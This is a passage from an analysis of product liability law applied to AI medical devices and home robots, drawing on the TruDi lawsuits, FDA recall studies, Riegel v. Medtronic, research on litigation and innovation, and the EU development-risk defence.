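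This ruling did not decide whether TruDi was defective, and Ralph could seek the same documents once she had sued. But a patient who must start an expensive lawsuit before seeing any test results may decide not to sue, which reduces the maker's expected liability.

Ralph sued in Dallas County. In January 2025 her lawyers asked the court to order evidence from Dean, who was not a party to the suit, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1436* (2026). Fernihough sued Acclarent and several manufacturers in federal court in Fort Worth. Both cases were still under way when Reuters published its investigation in February 2026, and neither court had found that the AI caused an injury.

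#### The alleged warning and the 80% goal

Fernihough alleges that Acclarent's president at the time, Jeff Hopkins, wanted AI in TruDi "as a marketing tool". When Acclarent consulted Dean about the plan, he allegedly warned that there were problems to resolve first. The suit claims that the company went ahead anyway, lowered its safety standards and set a goal of only 80% accuracy for some of the new technology.

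Reuters could not establish whether Dean gave the warning, because a court order keeps the supporting material confidential. Hopkins did not respond to Reuters' request for comment. Acclarent denies the allegations in both suits.

If Dean did give the warning, it would suggest that Acclarent knew about a danger before it released the software. But Acclarent could argue that Dean knew about the danger too, so a better warning would not have changed what he did. Under the learned-intermediary rule, that argument could defeat a failure-to-warn claim, leaving the patients to prove a design defect.

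The learned-intermediary rule assumes that the doctor uses independent judgement, and a court might reasonably ask whether a doctor paid to advise the manufacturer can be treated as independent. Dean had been a consultant for Acclarent since 2014 and received more than $550,000 in fees through 2024, at least $135,000 of it related to TruDi. Nothing public shows that these payments affected his decisions, and Integra says he no longer consults on TruDi. Dean's lawyer said he could not comment because of patient privacy and the litigation.

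#### "We only distributed it"

Acclarent also says it did not design or manufacture TruDi. Texas law generally protects a seller that did not make the product from liability, with exceptions for sellers that took part in the design or knew about the defect. If no exception applies, the patients would have to recover damages from another company.

It is unclear from public documents who made TruDi. The FDA lists Acclarent under the heading "Recalling Firm/Manufacturer", which could mean either. It names another Johnson & Johnson company, Biosense Webster, as the company that first applied for permission to sell the device. Walker describes Acclarent as the manufacturer of the navigation and balloon system used on Ralph, but only in summarising the background to a dispute about evidence.

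The allegations about Hopkins and the 80% goal could therefore matter even if Acclarent never built a unit. If Fernihough proves them, they would suggest that Acclarent helped decide how the AI should work.

### How often makers recall AI devices

The TruDi cases concern one product. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, a 2025 research letter in JAMA Health Forum by Lee, Kramer and colleagues, covers all 950 AI devices the FDA had cleared by late 2024. The researchers looked up each device in the agency's recall database and checked whether its maker had reported any clinical validation, meaning tests on patients or on existing patient data.

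The study found 182 recalls involving 60 devices, or 6.3% of the devices studied. Errors in diagnosis or measurement accounted for 109 of the recalls. Devices whose makers reported no validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7), after adjusting for company type, year of clearance and medical specialty. Publicly traded companies made 53% of the devices but accounted for 92% of the recalls.

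About 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly double the figure for all devices cleared by the same route. This comparison covers only the timing of recalls, so it doesn't show that AI devices are twice as likely to be recalled. The share of early recalls is also higher because many of the devices were new, and one cleared in 2023 could not yet have had a recall in its fifth year. The Department of Health and Human Services, which includes the FDA, told Healthcare Brew (2025) that it could not confirm the letter's numbers.

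A later study gives weaker support for a link between recalls and a lack of validation. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, followed 903 devices, 43 of which had been recalled by their makers. The recall rate was 7.8% for devices without a clinical study and 2.6% for those with one. But after accounting for other differences, the researchers estimated that a typical device's risk of recall in the first year was 4.9% without a study and 3.7% with one, and the uncertainty ranges overlapped heavily.

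The clearest difference was between software sold on its own and software built into a physical device. Makers had recalled 2.1% of the standalone products and 12.1% of the combined ones. After adjustment, the hazard of a recall was about 4.5 times as high for the combined products (95% credible interval 1.9 to 10.7). Physical devices have more parts that can fail, so the difference does not show that their AI was worse.

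Neither study measured the effect of lawsuits. A recall can also be a sign of a careful maker, since a company that never looks for faults will find fewer to correct. But the studies suggest that many makers have little clinical evidence to show a court. Most AI devices reach the market through the FDA's 510(k) route, which requires a maker to show that its device is substantially equivalent to an existing one, which may have no AI. According to *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (2026), the route does not require makers to test clinical effectiveness in advance.

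### What an 80% accuracy target would mean in court

Whether 80% accuracy is alarming for software that guides instruments near the brain depends on what Acclarent was measuring. Errors in one case out of five might be harmless if the software only suggested a slightly longer path than necessary. If it put an instrument on the wrong side of an artery that often, surgeons would probably have abandoned it within weeks.

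Under the risk-utility test, a court would compare the harm from those errors with the AI's benefits and with a feasible safer design. The obvious alternative for Fernihough and Ralph to propose is the earlier version of TruDi, which was sold for about three years without machine learning. One of the suits alleges that this version was arguably safer. The maker could hardly call it impracticable, but could argue that it was less useful or no safer. The patients could also propose a more accurate model, or one that switches off its guidance near the carotid artery.

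A hypothetical example shows what the test records would have to contain. Surgeons use a navigation system in 10,000 operations, and its AI saves $500 of operating time in each. The AI makes 2,000 errors at 80% accuracy and 500 at 95%. Reaching 95% would cost $2 million in extra training data and testing. One in five of the errors that surgeons miss causes an injury, costing $3 million on average. The table gives the net benefit of each version compared with having no AI.

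| Version | Time saved | Extra training and testing | Net benefit if surgeons miss 1 error in 200 | Net benefit if surgeons miss 1 error in 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| AI at 80% | $5m | $0 | −$1m | +$2.6m |
| AI at 95% | $5m | $2m | +$1.5m | +$2.4m |

If surgeons miss one error in 200, the 80% version causes two injuries and is worse than no AI. The 95% version is better than both, so the claimants would have a strong case that the maker should have kept training. If surgeons miss one error in 500, the 80% version is slightly better than the other two, and the 80% target looks defensible.

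A developer would therefore need to test surgeons working with the software as well as the software alone. It would also need to record where errors occurred, because an error beside the carotid artery is far more dangerous than one in an empty sinus. The test records could be the maker's best evidence if the 80% version had passed, but they could be the patients' best evidence, and might support punitive damages, if engineers had measured dangerous errors and released the software anyway.

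This gives a developer a reason to test thoroughly if it expects good results and to avoid creating records if it expects bad ones. Which reason is stronger depends partly on which side bears the burden of proof, because missing records mostly hurt that side. In Texas the patient bears the burden, but the maker would bear it if a California court applied the *Barker* rule to such a device.

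## Riegel v. Medtronic and the measured effect of lawsuits on device makers

Erin Ralph's lawyer feared that preemption would block her suit over TruDi. In *Riegel v. Medtronic, Inc.* (2008), the U.S. Supreme Court drew the line between medical devices that preemption protects and those it leaves exposed to lawsuits. The ruling suddenly reduced the threat of lawsuits for one group of makers, so economists could compare them with makers who still faced it.

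### Which devices are immune

In 1996 Charles Riegel's doctor used a Medtronic balloon catheter to widen a coronary artery. The label advised against using it in heavily calcified arteries, like Riegel's, and against inflating it beyond eight atmospheres. The doctor inflated it to ten, and it burst. Riegel needed life support and emergency bypass surgery. He and his wife sued Medtronic under New York law, alleging that the catheter's design, labelling and manufacture were defective.

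A 1976 federal statute bars states from imposing safety requirements on a medical device that are "different from, or in addition to" the federal ones. In Riegel v. Medtronic, eight of nine justices held that the statute blocks most product liability claims over a device that has passed premarket approval, the FDA's strictest process. The agency spends an average of 1,200 hours on each application and weighs the device's benefits against its risks. After approval, the maker needs the FDA's permission for any change that would affect safety. A jury that found the design defective would in effect require a different device from the one the FDA had approved.

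*Riegel* does not protect the makers of most devices, including most AI devices, because these reach the market through the 510(k) route, which requires only substantial equivalence to an existing device. The Court held in 1996 that this review was "focused on equivalence, not safety" and did not displace state claims. In 2005 the FDA cleared 3,148 devices through 510(k) and granted premarket approval to 32.

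Justice Scalia, writing for the Court, argued that a jury sees the patient a design has injured but not the patients it has helped. The worry is fair, although the risk-utility test tells juries to weigh a design's benefits. Justice Ginsburg dissented, arguing that Congress meant to displace state approval schemes such as California's, not to take away injured people's right to sue.

Patients can still sue if the maker broke the FDA's rules. Lawsuits therefore give a maker with premarket approval a reason to build exactly what the FDA approved, but little reason to improve the design. Gentry and McMichael (2020), in *Responses to Liability Immunization*, found that approvals of high-risk kinds of device rose after *Riegel* relative to low-risk ones. They also found that doctors changed how they treated patients, which is consistent with liability shifting from makers to doctors.

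This kind of immunity covers the version of a device that the FDA approved, so a maker that wanted to retrain a device's learned policy to fix a rare error might first have to apply for permission. The FDA has tried to ease this burden by letting makers of AI devices get planned changes approved in advance. Household robots and self-driving cars go through no comparable federal approval before sale, so their makers cannot rely on *Riegel*.

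### New products during a lawsuit

*Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2024) follows 45 leading device companies from 1995 to 2020. It counts each company's applications to sell new devices in 2,089 product categories and matches them to 37 multidistrict litigations. In a multidistrict litigation, one federal judge handles the early stages of many similar claims, often thousands. The 37 litigations contained 215,483 claims against 16 of the companies.

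In device categories where a company faced litigation at some point, it had a 37% chance of submitting an application in a year without active litigation. During litigation, which typically lasted about seven years, that chance fell by roughly 15 percentage points, or about 40%. Other companies selling the same kind of device also became less likely to submit an application, by about 6 percentage points.

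The slowdown did not spread to closely related categories, where defendants submitted as many applications as before, and they submitted slightly more elsewhere in the same medical specialty. In the litigated categories, applications returned to their earlier level in about the second year after the litigation ended. Patenting did not fall, and in the affected fields it rose. The companies apparently kept inventing but delayed bringing new devices to market.

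That pattern doesn't support the common claim that lawsuits stop companies from innovating. But a seven-year delay could still harm patients if the new device would have been safer than the one already in use.

### Separating the lawsuits from the bad products

Dangerous products attract lawsuits, but they might slow a company's development of new devices even if nobody sued. Galasso and Luo therefore looked for events that changed the risk of litigation for reasons unrelated to a company's development plans.

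Between 1999 and 2019 the FDA let makers of about 100 kinds of device report many injuries and malfunctions in bulk, and it kept the resulting 5.8 million reports in a database hidden from the public. Kaiser Health News revealed the programme in 2019. Plaintiffs' lawyers search the FDA's public database for potential cases, but they could not see these reports. Galasso and Luo found that every extra thousand public reports was associated with a 0.4 percentage point rise in the chance of litigation, while extra hidden reports made no difference. Companies that had sold certain devices in the late 1990s were more likely to know about the programme, which gave the researchers a second way to isolate the effect of litigation.

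After the 2008 *Riegel* ruling, the litigation rate for devices with premarket approval fell by 3.1 percentage points relative to high-risk 510(k) devices. Among devices with premarket approval, litigation had reduced the chance of a new application by 12 percentage points before the ruling but had no detectable effect afterwards. Galasso and Luo suggest that the remaining suits were less often about design and so gave companies less reason to hold back new designs. But the data after 2008 are too limited to rule out an effect as large as the earlier one.

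Using these events, Galasso and Luo again found that litigation reduces new applications. But the sizes of their three estimates are not believable, because they imply that a probability fell by 109, 141 and 353 percentage points, and it cannot fall by more than 100. The estimates are still useful evidence that lawsuits cause some of the slowdown, but the 40% figure comes from the simpler comparison, which cannot fully separate the effect of the lawsuits from that of the products' other problems.

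The result about hidden reports also matters for robots. If lawyers find cases through public incident data, a developer's share of losses, q, depends partly on whether anyone publishes reports of its robots' incidents. US makers of household products must report dangerous defects to the Consumer Product Safety Commission, but the law restricts what the commission may publish about a named company. A home robot could therefore injure many people before a lawyer noticed the pattern.

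### Did the devices become safer?

Galasso and Luo measured safety by counting the problems that people later reported with each company's new devices, and by searching patent titles and abstracts for words such as "safe", "error" and "failure". The table compares the periods during and after litigation with the period before it. The percentages in the first two rows are approximate conversions from the study's logarithms.

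| Measure | During litigation | After litigation |
|---|---|---|
| All later reports of problems with new devices | 60% fewer | 92% fewer |
| Later reports of injuries and deaths | 75% fewer | 98% fewer |
| Share of reports involving injury or death | Down 21 points | Down 47 points |
| Chance of filing a safety patent in a given field and year | Up 3.1 points | No clear change |
| Share of patents concerned with safety | Up 1.7 points | No clear change |

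The estimated falls in reported injuries are very large but imprecise. The 98% figure is consistent with a true fall of anywhere from about 36% to almost 100%. Galasso and Luo also had no data on how often doctors used each device, so part of the fall could be due to doctors using the new devices less.

The share of reports involving injury or death is better evidence, because halving the number of operations would not by itself change that share. But the share could also have fallen because doctors stopped using such devices on their sickest patients. Lawyers also choose products with unusually bad records, so a company's next product would probably look better even if nobody had sued.

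The patent results don't depend on the missing usage data, and they are much smaller. About 6.6% of all device patents in the sample concerned safety, so a rise of 1.7 points is noticeable but modest. The rise also disappeared when the litigation ended. Companies may have kept using what they had invented, which would explain why later devices still had better records.

#### Devices that lost their legal protection

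Rogers (2025), in *Regulating the Innovators*, studied a change that was nearly the reverse of *Riegel*. In the 1990s, complying with FDA rules gave the makers of many devices in the agency's middle risk class some protection from lawsuits. When the FDA moved simple products such as ventilator tubing into its lowest risk class, their makers no longer needed clearance, but they lost that protection.

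Reported hospitalisations for these products fell by 61% to 71% a year compared with similar devices. New patents became roughly twice as likely to emphasise safety. Among the devices for which Rogers had usage data, the decline in serious events remained after adjusting for how often doctors used them.

Lighter regulation also brought in new competitors, who might have improved safety for other reasons. Two further results suggest that liability was the cause. Safety improved mostly at large companies, as Shavell's theory of insolvent defendants predicts. And safety didn't change when the FDA deregulated another group of devices in 2015, after those devices had already lost their legal protection.

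This is the best evidence so far that makers respond to expected liability by making safer products. It also suggests that a robotics start-up would respond less than a large carmaker. Rogers proposes requiring small companies to carry liability insurance, so that an insurer with money at stake would check their safety.

### Why a defendant might delay a safer design

Galasso and Luo found that applications fell soon after litigation began and stayed low until it ended, whether it lasted less or more than seven years. The time needed to develop a safer device could explain some of this slowdown, but if it were the only cause, applications should have recovered during the longer cases. Galasso and Luo think that defendants also waited because a redesign could help claimants show that the old product was defective, and people in the industry told them the same thing.

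For example, a robot maker might face 200 claims of $500,000 each, with each claimant having a 30% chance of winning. A software update would prevent 20 more injuries of the same size, saving the maker $3 million in expected liability. But if juries heard about the update, the existing claimants' chances would rise to 35%, adding $5 million to the maker's expected liability. The maker would save $2 million by waiting, while 20 more people would suffer a total of $10 million in harm.

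#### The rule on later repairs

Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence is meant to remove this reason for waiting. It bars the use of later improvements to prove a defect, negligence or the need for a warning. If the rule kept the claimants' chances to 31% in the example, the update would cost the maker only $1 million in the pending cases, and the maker would release it at once.

Besides the exception for showing that a change was feasible, the protection has other gaps. The claimant's lawyers can usually obtain documents about the change before trial, even if the jury will never see them. Many courts also allow a company's investigation of an accident as evidence because they treat it as separate from the repair.

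State rules also vary. In *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974), the Supreme Court of California refused to apply the state's version of the rule to strict product liability. The court thought it unrealistic that a mass producer would leave a danger in place, and risk more lawsuits and bad publicity, just to keep evidence of an improvement from a jury. Galasso and Luo's results give some reason to doubt that reasoning. In Texas, a maker's written notice to buyers about a defect can be used against it to prove the defect.

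#### Software updates

The federal rule covers only measures taken after the claimant's injury. That limit works reasonably well for a tyre that its maker redesigns once in ten years, but a robot developer may release an update every few weeks. Suppose a robot scalds a child in March, the developer releases a fix in April, and a robot without the fix scalds another child in May. The first child's family cannot use the April update to prove a defect, but the second child's family can, because the update came before that child's injury.

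The exception for feasibility could also put the developer in a difficult position. If it argued that no training available in March would have stopped the robot from pouring, the March family could answer with the April update. Dropping that argument to keep the update out of evidence would mean giving up one of the developer's best arguments in a state that requires a reasonable alternative design.

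A software update can also be unusually strong evidence. A lawyer with access to both versions could run them on the robot's recorded sensor data and show that the new one stops. Uber did something similar when it simulated the Tempe crash with newer software. Redesigns of physical products rarely allow such a direct test of whether the change would have prevented the injury.

However, waiting is riskier for a software company than for a device maker. A software company can often fix every robot in its fleet within days, so a jury may find a delay of months hard to forgive and add punitive damages. Cruise issued its corrected software a month after its car dragged a pedestrian, although regulators had already taken away its permits by then. The seven-year delays among device makers are therefore a poor guide to how long a robot developer would wait. A developer is more likely to release the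 fix quickly and describe it vaguely, which protects users but makes it harder for other developers to learn from the failure.

### When patients sue the supplier

Lawsuits did much more damage to innovation when they targeted a supplier. *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2022) examines what happened after Vitek, the leading maker of jaw implants, went bankrupt in 1990. Implant patients then sued DuPont, which had supplied a polymer for the implants and had far more money. At about the same time, silicone suppliers faced many suits over breast implants.

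Big chemical companies sold only a small part of their output to implant makers, so many stopped supplying them altogether. In an earlier draft, Galasso and Luo (2019) estimate that patenting of other implants fell 36% relative to other medical devices. The suppliers' own polymer patenting didn't fall, because they had plenty of other customers. Foreign implant makers, who could more easily buy from foreign suppliers, were less affected.

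Congress responded in 1998 by exempting materials suppliers from liability if they had no part in designing or producing the implant. Implant patenting recovered gradually four to five years later.

A company that sells a general-purpose AI model to robot makers could behave as the chemical companies did. If it earns $1 million a year from home-robot start-ups and expects to pay $1.5 million a year for their accidents, it will raise its price, forbid the use of its model in homes, or stop selling to them. A start-up's promise to cover the losses is worth little if the start-up would go bankrupt first. Galasso and Luo say this could happen in AI and robotics, because harms are hard to predict and many innovators are small.

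Extending the 1998 exemption to AI models would be risky, though. DuPont sold a raw material and left implant makers to test whether it was safe in a jaw. A company that trains a vision-language-action model may have chosen the data that determines whether the robot pours when a hand is in the way. Exempting it would remove liability from the company best placed to fix the problem. A narrower exemption could protect a supplier of general image-recognition software but not a company that trains its model to control robot arms.

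#### Liability for the user

Holding users liable can also encourage safer technology. In a 2017 study, Galasso and Luo compared states that had reduced doctors' malpractice liability with states that had not, and found that medical-device patenting fell in the states that had reduced it. Doctors who expect to pay for injuries want equipment that prevents them, so device makers lose some of that demand when doctors' liability is reduced.

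This makes it more plausible that a hospital covering a robot maker's losses would demand safer robots. Few families could do the same, because they cannot compare how two companies trained their models.

### Is product liability worth its cost?

A. Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell argued in *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability* (2010) that the costs of lawsuits over widely sold products often exceed the benefits, even if lawsuits make some products safer. Buyers avoid products with a bad reputation, and regulators set safety standards, so the threat of lawsuits adds little. Many victims already have insurance that covers part of their losses. Legal and administrative costs come to roughly a dollar for every dollar victims receive. They looked at studies of small aircraft, cars and a childhood vaccine, and found no good evidence that liability had made these products safer.

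John Goldberg and Benjamin Zipursky replied the same year in *The Easy Case for Products Liability Law*. They objected that a lack of statistical evidence does not show that liability has no effect, and that markets and regulators often miss dangers that lawsuits reveal. They also rejected the idea that only deterrence and compensation matter. In their view, the law gives injured people a right to hold a wrongdoer to account, which is valuable even if it prevents no accidents.

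The later device studies, especially Rogers's, weaken Polinsky and Shavell's claim that liability adds little safety. They don't show whether the added safety is worth the legal costs, because none of them put a value on both. The argument that markets already push companies to make safe products is also weaker when the victim is a bystander. A buyer may avoid a robot that burns its owner, but has less reason to pay extra for one that is careful around delivery drivers.

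Polinsky and Shavell accepted that the case for liability is stronger where market forces and regulation are weak. Both are weak for new home robots, because the robots have short safety records, buyers know little about how they fail, and no agency tests their learned policies before sale. If robots became as common and as closely regulated as cars, Polinsky and Shavell's argument against liability would apply to them more strongly.

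#### What pilots did when makers stopped paying

Liability can also make users less careful if they expect the manufacturer to pay for accidents. Eric Helland and Alexander Tabarrok tested this in *Product Liability and Moral Hazard* (2012). A 1994 federal law had ended manufacturers' liability for most small aircraft once the planes were 18 years old, so liability for each plane ended on a known date. They found that the probability of an accident fell by about 14% when liability ended. Owners retired old planes, and pilots flew less at night, wore seat belts more often and filed more flight plans. Accidents that did not involve mechanical failure fell noticeably.

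This is good evidence that some users respond to liability, but pilots are unusual because they are trained, control most of what happens, and can die in the crashes they cause. The owner of a home robot may be in another room when it picks up the kettle, and so unable to intervene. The study is more relevant to supervised systems such as Autopilot, where George McGee could have prevented the crash by looking up.

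The law also provides little evidence about the design of new aircraft, because manufacturers remained liable for each plane's first 18 years and could do little to redesign planes they had sold two decades earlier.

### From medical devices to learned policies

Most of this evidence concerns physical products whose makers need government permission to sell a new version. Galasso and Luo could count applications and patents, but a robot developer can change its learned policy overnight without filing either. Those counts would therefore miss improvements from monthly software updates or better training data.

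Rogers also found that moving a device into a less regulated class tended to improve safety only when that kind of device had been in use for a long time. For devices moved from the middle class to the lowest, the break-even age was about 63 years. By then makers know how a product fails and what to do about it. The developer of a home robot may fear lawsuits just as much but not know which situation will cause the next injury, so it may restrict what the robot can do before working out how to train it better.

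Researchers could measure lawsuits' effect on robots more directly by running successive versions of a company's software, from before and after it was sued, through the same simulated hazards. *SafeVLA-Bench* already scores policies in roughly this way. But developers hold the old versions, and a developer facing claims would have little reason to share them.

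## A German airbag ruling and the defence that a defect could not have been discovered

The developer of a home robot may know that its learned policy will sometimes fail but not know which situation will cause the failure. In most of Europe, it could try to rely on that ignorance in court. Under the development-risk defence, a maker pays nothing for a defective product if it proves that the state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. If the defence succeeds, q, the developer's share of the loss, falls to zero for that injury. Whether it succeeds depends largely on what exactly must have been undiscoverable, a question that Germany's Federal Court of Justice answered in a case about airbags.

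### Airbags that fired without a crash

On 24 April 2003, two side airbags in a BMW 330d fired without a collision. The driver said he had hit a pothole or swerved onto an unpaved verge. He alleged that the airbags had injured his carotid artery and that the injury caused a stroke. According to the expert evidence, hard blows to the underside had made the car vibrate much as it would in a crash. DGUV's *Zur Haftung eines Fahrzeugherstellers für die Fehlauslösung von Airbags* (2009) reprints the full ruling (VI ZR 107/08).

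The airbags had behaved as BMW designed them to, so there was no manufacturing defect. An appeal court in Jena also rejected the claims about design and warnings, reasoning that better systems were expensive and not yet state of the art. It also found that BMW had learned of the danger in this model only in August 2000, months after the car was first registered, from a government research report on 692 accidents with suspected airbag malfunctions.

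On 16 June 2009 the Federal Court overturned that decision and sent the case back to Jena. It did not find BMW liable, but it set out what a maker must do about a danger that it knows of or could discover:

- If a safer design is ready for series production and its cost is reasonable, the maker must use it.
- If no such design exists, the maker must weigh the danger against the product's benefits and decide whether it may sell the product at all.
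- If it may sell the product, it must warn users of dangers they would not already know about. Where people's health is at stake, a serious suspicion of harm is enough to require a warning.

The expert had said that carmakers could fit ultrasonic sensors around a car to confirm contact with an object before the airbags fired. The Federal Court thought the Jena judges had probably confused what was technically possible with what the industry usually did. The two can differ because a whole industry can lag behind the technology. The Jena judges had also made no findings about whether the sensors' cost was reasonable. In *Benavides*, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce objected that the safety features Tesla had left out were not standard in 2019. That objection would carry less weight in Germany, where a court would ask whether the features were ready for production.

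In 1999, after side airbags misfired in Mexico and the United States, BMW recalled an earlier version of the car and changed the control software. The claimant's car had a newer airbag system with software that BMW had revised again, and the Jena court thought BMW was entitled to believe that it had removed the danger. The Federal Court disagreed, holding that a maker that wrongly believes it has fixed a known danger cannot use the development-risk defence. BMW knew that side airbags in this series of cars could fire without a crash, so it did not matter that BMW did not know the new software would still allow this.

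The court therefore looked for the general risk of failure in the chosen design, rather than the particular fault that caused the injury. A developer that retrained its robot's policy after one scalding, and sincerely believed this had solved the problem, would be in much the same position as BMW if the robot scalded someone else.

A producer can still win the case if this defence fails, because the claimant must prove a defect. In 2023 the same court found no liability for the risk that a hip implant would break, a ruling that Voigt (2024) discusses in *(Medizin-)Produkthaftung zwischen traditionellem und extensivem Produktfehlerbegriff*.

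### The 1985 wording and how judges read it

The defence comes from Article 7(e) of the 1985 European directive that introduced strict product liability across the member states. The maker must prove that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available when it first supplied the product.

Britain worded its version differently, asking whether "a producer of products of the same description" might be expected to have discovered the defect. The European Commission sued, arguing that this turned strict liability into negligence, because a maker could escape by showing that it had taken its industry's usual precautions. In *Commission of the European Communities v United Kingdom* (1997), the European Court of Justice dismissed the action, since no British court had yet read the words that way. But it also explained that the test under Article 7(e)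 is the objective state of knowledge, including the most advanced, regardless of what the maker itself knew or what its industry usually did.

But the knowledge must have been accessible when the maker put the product into circulation. The court's adviser, Advocate General Tesauro, contrasted an American study in an international journal with one by a researcher in Manchuria, published in Chinese in a local journal that did not circulate outside the region. It would be unreasonable to expect a European maker to know of the Manchurian study. A robotics paper posted online in English is accessible, and machine translation makes ignorance of a Chinese one harder to excuse.

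#### Infected blood

*A and others v National Blood Authority and another* (2001), an English High Court decision, concerned 114 people who had caught hepatitis C from blood or blood products. Doctors knew that some donated blood carried the infection, but for part of the period nobody could test a particular bag for it. The blood authorities argued that the defence should cover a defect they could not find in the individual bag.

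Mr Justice Burton rejected this argument. He held that once a risk is known, a producer that continues to supply the product does so at its own risk, even if it cannot tell which units are dangerous. The defence might cover a product with an occasional flaw before anyone knew of the problem, but not afterwards.

Burton also held that patients were entitled to expect clean blood, whether or not the authorities could have prevented the infection. This part of his ruling is stricter on makers than the German approach, in which courts weigh the cost and feasibility of a safer design when deciding whether a product was defective. Later English judges have been more willing to consider whether a maker could have avoided the danger. Burton acknowledged that a known risk might not make a product defective if the public fully understood and accepted it, but nobody had warned the patients.

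A Dutch court had reached the opposite result in 1999. *Analysis of the Economic Impact of the Development Risk Clause*, by Alaimo, Alessi and colleagues, reports that a patient contracted HIV from blood that had passed two required tests. The court accepted the defence because equipment for a third, experimental test was not yet available, and because the small remaining chance of infection was not general knowledge.

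HVBG's *Haftung für fehlerhafte Produkte* (1996) records a German Federal Court ruling that the defence can cover design defects but not manufacturing defects. A mineral-water bottle had exploded and injured a nine-year-old girl's eye. Makers had long known that hairline cracks could make such bottles explode, so failing to find the crack in this one was no excuse. Most cases about learned policies would concern design defects, so the defence would remain possible.

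### The state of the art in American courts

American law has no single equivalent of Article 7(e). In states that follow the Third Restatement, a claimant has to show that the design or warning failed to deal with a foreseeable risk. The injured person therefore usually has to prove what could have been known about the risk as part of proving the defect, whereas in Europe the maker has to prove that the defect was undiscoverable.

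Some American courts have been stricter on makers, and others more lenient. In *Beshada v. Johns-Manville* (1982), the New Jersey Supreme Court refused to let asbestos makers argue that nobody had known of the danger when they sold their products. Two years later, in *Feldman v. Lederle Laboratories*, it largely limited that ruling to the circumstances of the asbestos case, but required the maker to prove that the danger could not have been known. The California Supreme Court held in *Anderson v. Owens-Corning Fiberglas* (1991) that a maker accused of failing to warn may show that the risk was not knowable. For design defects, California's *Barker* test lets the jury judge the product with hindsight.

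Alaimo and colleagues think that European law as written is, if anything, stricter than American law, because American courts ask whether a design was reasonable, which brings their test closer to negligence. They attribute the heavier burden on companies in the United States to juries, unpredictable damages, lawyers' fees and the search for evidence in company files. They estimated from interviews that insuring European exports to the United States could cost two to ten times as much as insuring exports to other places.

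### General tendency or specific failure

A claimant scalded by a home robot would cite the airbag and blood rulings to argue that the defence fails if the developer knew of the general risk. Developers know that learned policies fail in situations their training did not cover. They cannot identify those situations in advance, but the blood authorities could not identify the infected bags either. The claimant would add that the developer should bear the risk because it chose to build the robot around a learned policy.

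The developer would answer that this reasoning would leave nobody able to use the defence, because every engineer knows that machines sometimes fail in unexpected ways. The blood authorities knew what the harm would be, and Burton put the infected share at about one bag in a hundred. A robot developer may not know what harm to expect or how often it will happen. Burton himself accepted that the defence exists to avoid discouraging innovation.

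The outcome depends on how broadly the court describes the danger:

| Description of the danger | Could anyone have discovered it? | Effect on the defence |
|---|---|---|
| Learned policies fail in unfamiliar situations | Yes, this is common knowledge among developers | Never available |
| A robot may continue a trained movement after it has become dangerous | Yes, at least since researchers published tests showing it | Unavailable for robots sold after that |
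| This robot pours when a hand in a patterned oven glove covers the cup | Only if someone thought of testing gloves | Possibly available |

The middle description is closest to the airbag ruling. The Federal Court asked about side airbags firing without a collision in this series of cars. It did not rely on the fact that electronics can fail, or ask whether BMW knew that a blow from this particular road would imitate a crash. If courts applied the same approach to robots, the defence would be available for a new kind of failure, but not for a new example of a known kind. The parties would then argue about what counts as a kind, and there is no precise way to settle that for a system that can fail in so many situations.

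#### Failures that nobody looked for

The defence in Article 7(e) depends on whether knowledge made it possible to discover the defect, so a defect can be discoverable even if nobody has discovered it. Lawyers disagree about whether the defence should fail whenever the technical means of discovery existed. Alaimo and colleagues argue that this strict view would be too harsh, citing thalidomide. Scientists began testing the drug on pregnant animals only after it had harmed babies, and needed time to find a species that showed the effect. The test was technically possible earlier, but nobody would have thought of using that species.

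Simulation raises the same problem for robots. A developer can easily build a virtual kitchen with a gloved hand over a cup, but it has to think of the glove or find it by chance. Suppose a policy fails in one household scene in a million. Three million random simulated trials would have about a 95% chance of exposing the failure. If each trial costs one cent, the search costs $30,000. If the policy fails in one scene in a billion, the same chance of finding the failure would require three billion trials and cost $30 million. Both failures are discoverable in principle, if the simulation is accurate enough to reproduce them.

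Scholars cited by Alaimo and colleagues disagree about whether cost should matter. Some would count only knowledge that a maker could feasibly afford to obtain, while others would ignore the maker's finances. A court that took the first view would probably reject the defence for the $30,000 search and might accept it for the $30 million one. That seems better, because the threat of liability would then encourage makers to run the searches most likely to be worth the money.

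### What published tests do to the defence

Publishing an adversarial test can remove the defence for every developer that sells a robot afterwards, including developers that never read the paper. After *HazardArena*, for example, a developer would struggle to argue in 2027 that nobody could have known that a robot that had learned to plug an object into a harmless slot might therefore plug one into a power socket.

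A developer could object that the researchers tested other models, which is reasonable where models behave differently. In *SayDo*, for instance, only the open-weight models became less safe when they controlled a robot arm. But BMW's defence failed despite its revised software, and a failure that several models share is probably a risk of the general approach.

Under the airbag ruling, a danger counts as discoverable as soon as knowledge of it is accessible, but a developer has to adopt a safer design only when it is ready for production. A training method that has worked on one robot arm in a laboratory may not be ready. In the meantime, the developer has to decide whether the robot is safe enough to sell. It also has to warn users and use whatever simpler protections are ready, such as a limit on the arm's force.

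Unpublished tests are more troublesome. Alaimo and colleagues argue that the state of the art does not include a company's private knowledge, so a maker that secretly knew of a danger might still escape strict liability. A court could easily reject this reading, since a defect that the maker did discover was evidently discoverable. The injured person could also sue for negligence, but in either case someone would have to find out about the secret test.

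### Protecting experiments or rewarding ignorance

The argument for the defence is that a developer cannot prevent injuries that nobody can foresee. Making it pay for them would raise its costs without helping it decide what to fix, and might keep a useful robot off the market. Insurance might not help. Insurers told Alaimo and colleagues that they could not assess these risks, and the researchers expected insurers to refuse cover in high-risk industries.

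But general protections, such as a slower robot arm or an emergency brake, also reduce the harm from failures that nobody can foresee. The defence weakens developers' incentive to add these protections, so it reduces safety more than the usual argument implies.

The defence can also discourage testing. Suppose a developer suspects that its robot has an unknown fault that will cause $4 million of harm. Finding the fault through tests would cost $1 million, and correcting it another $1 million. If the developer spends this $2 million, nobody is hurt. If it does not test, it pays the $4 million only if a court rejects the defence, so it will test only if it thinks the chance of rejection is above 50%.

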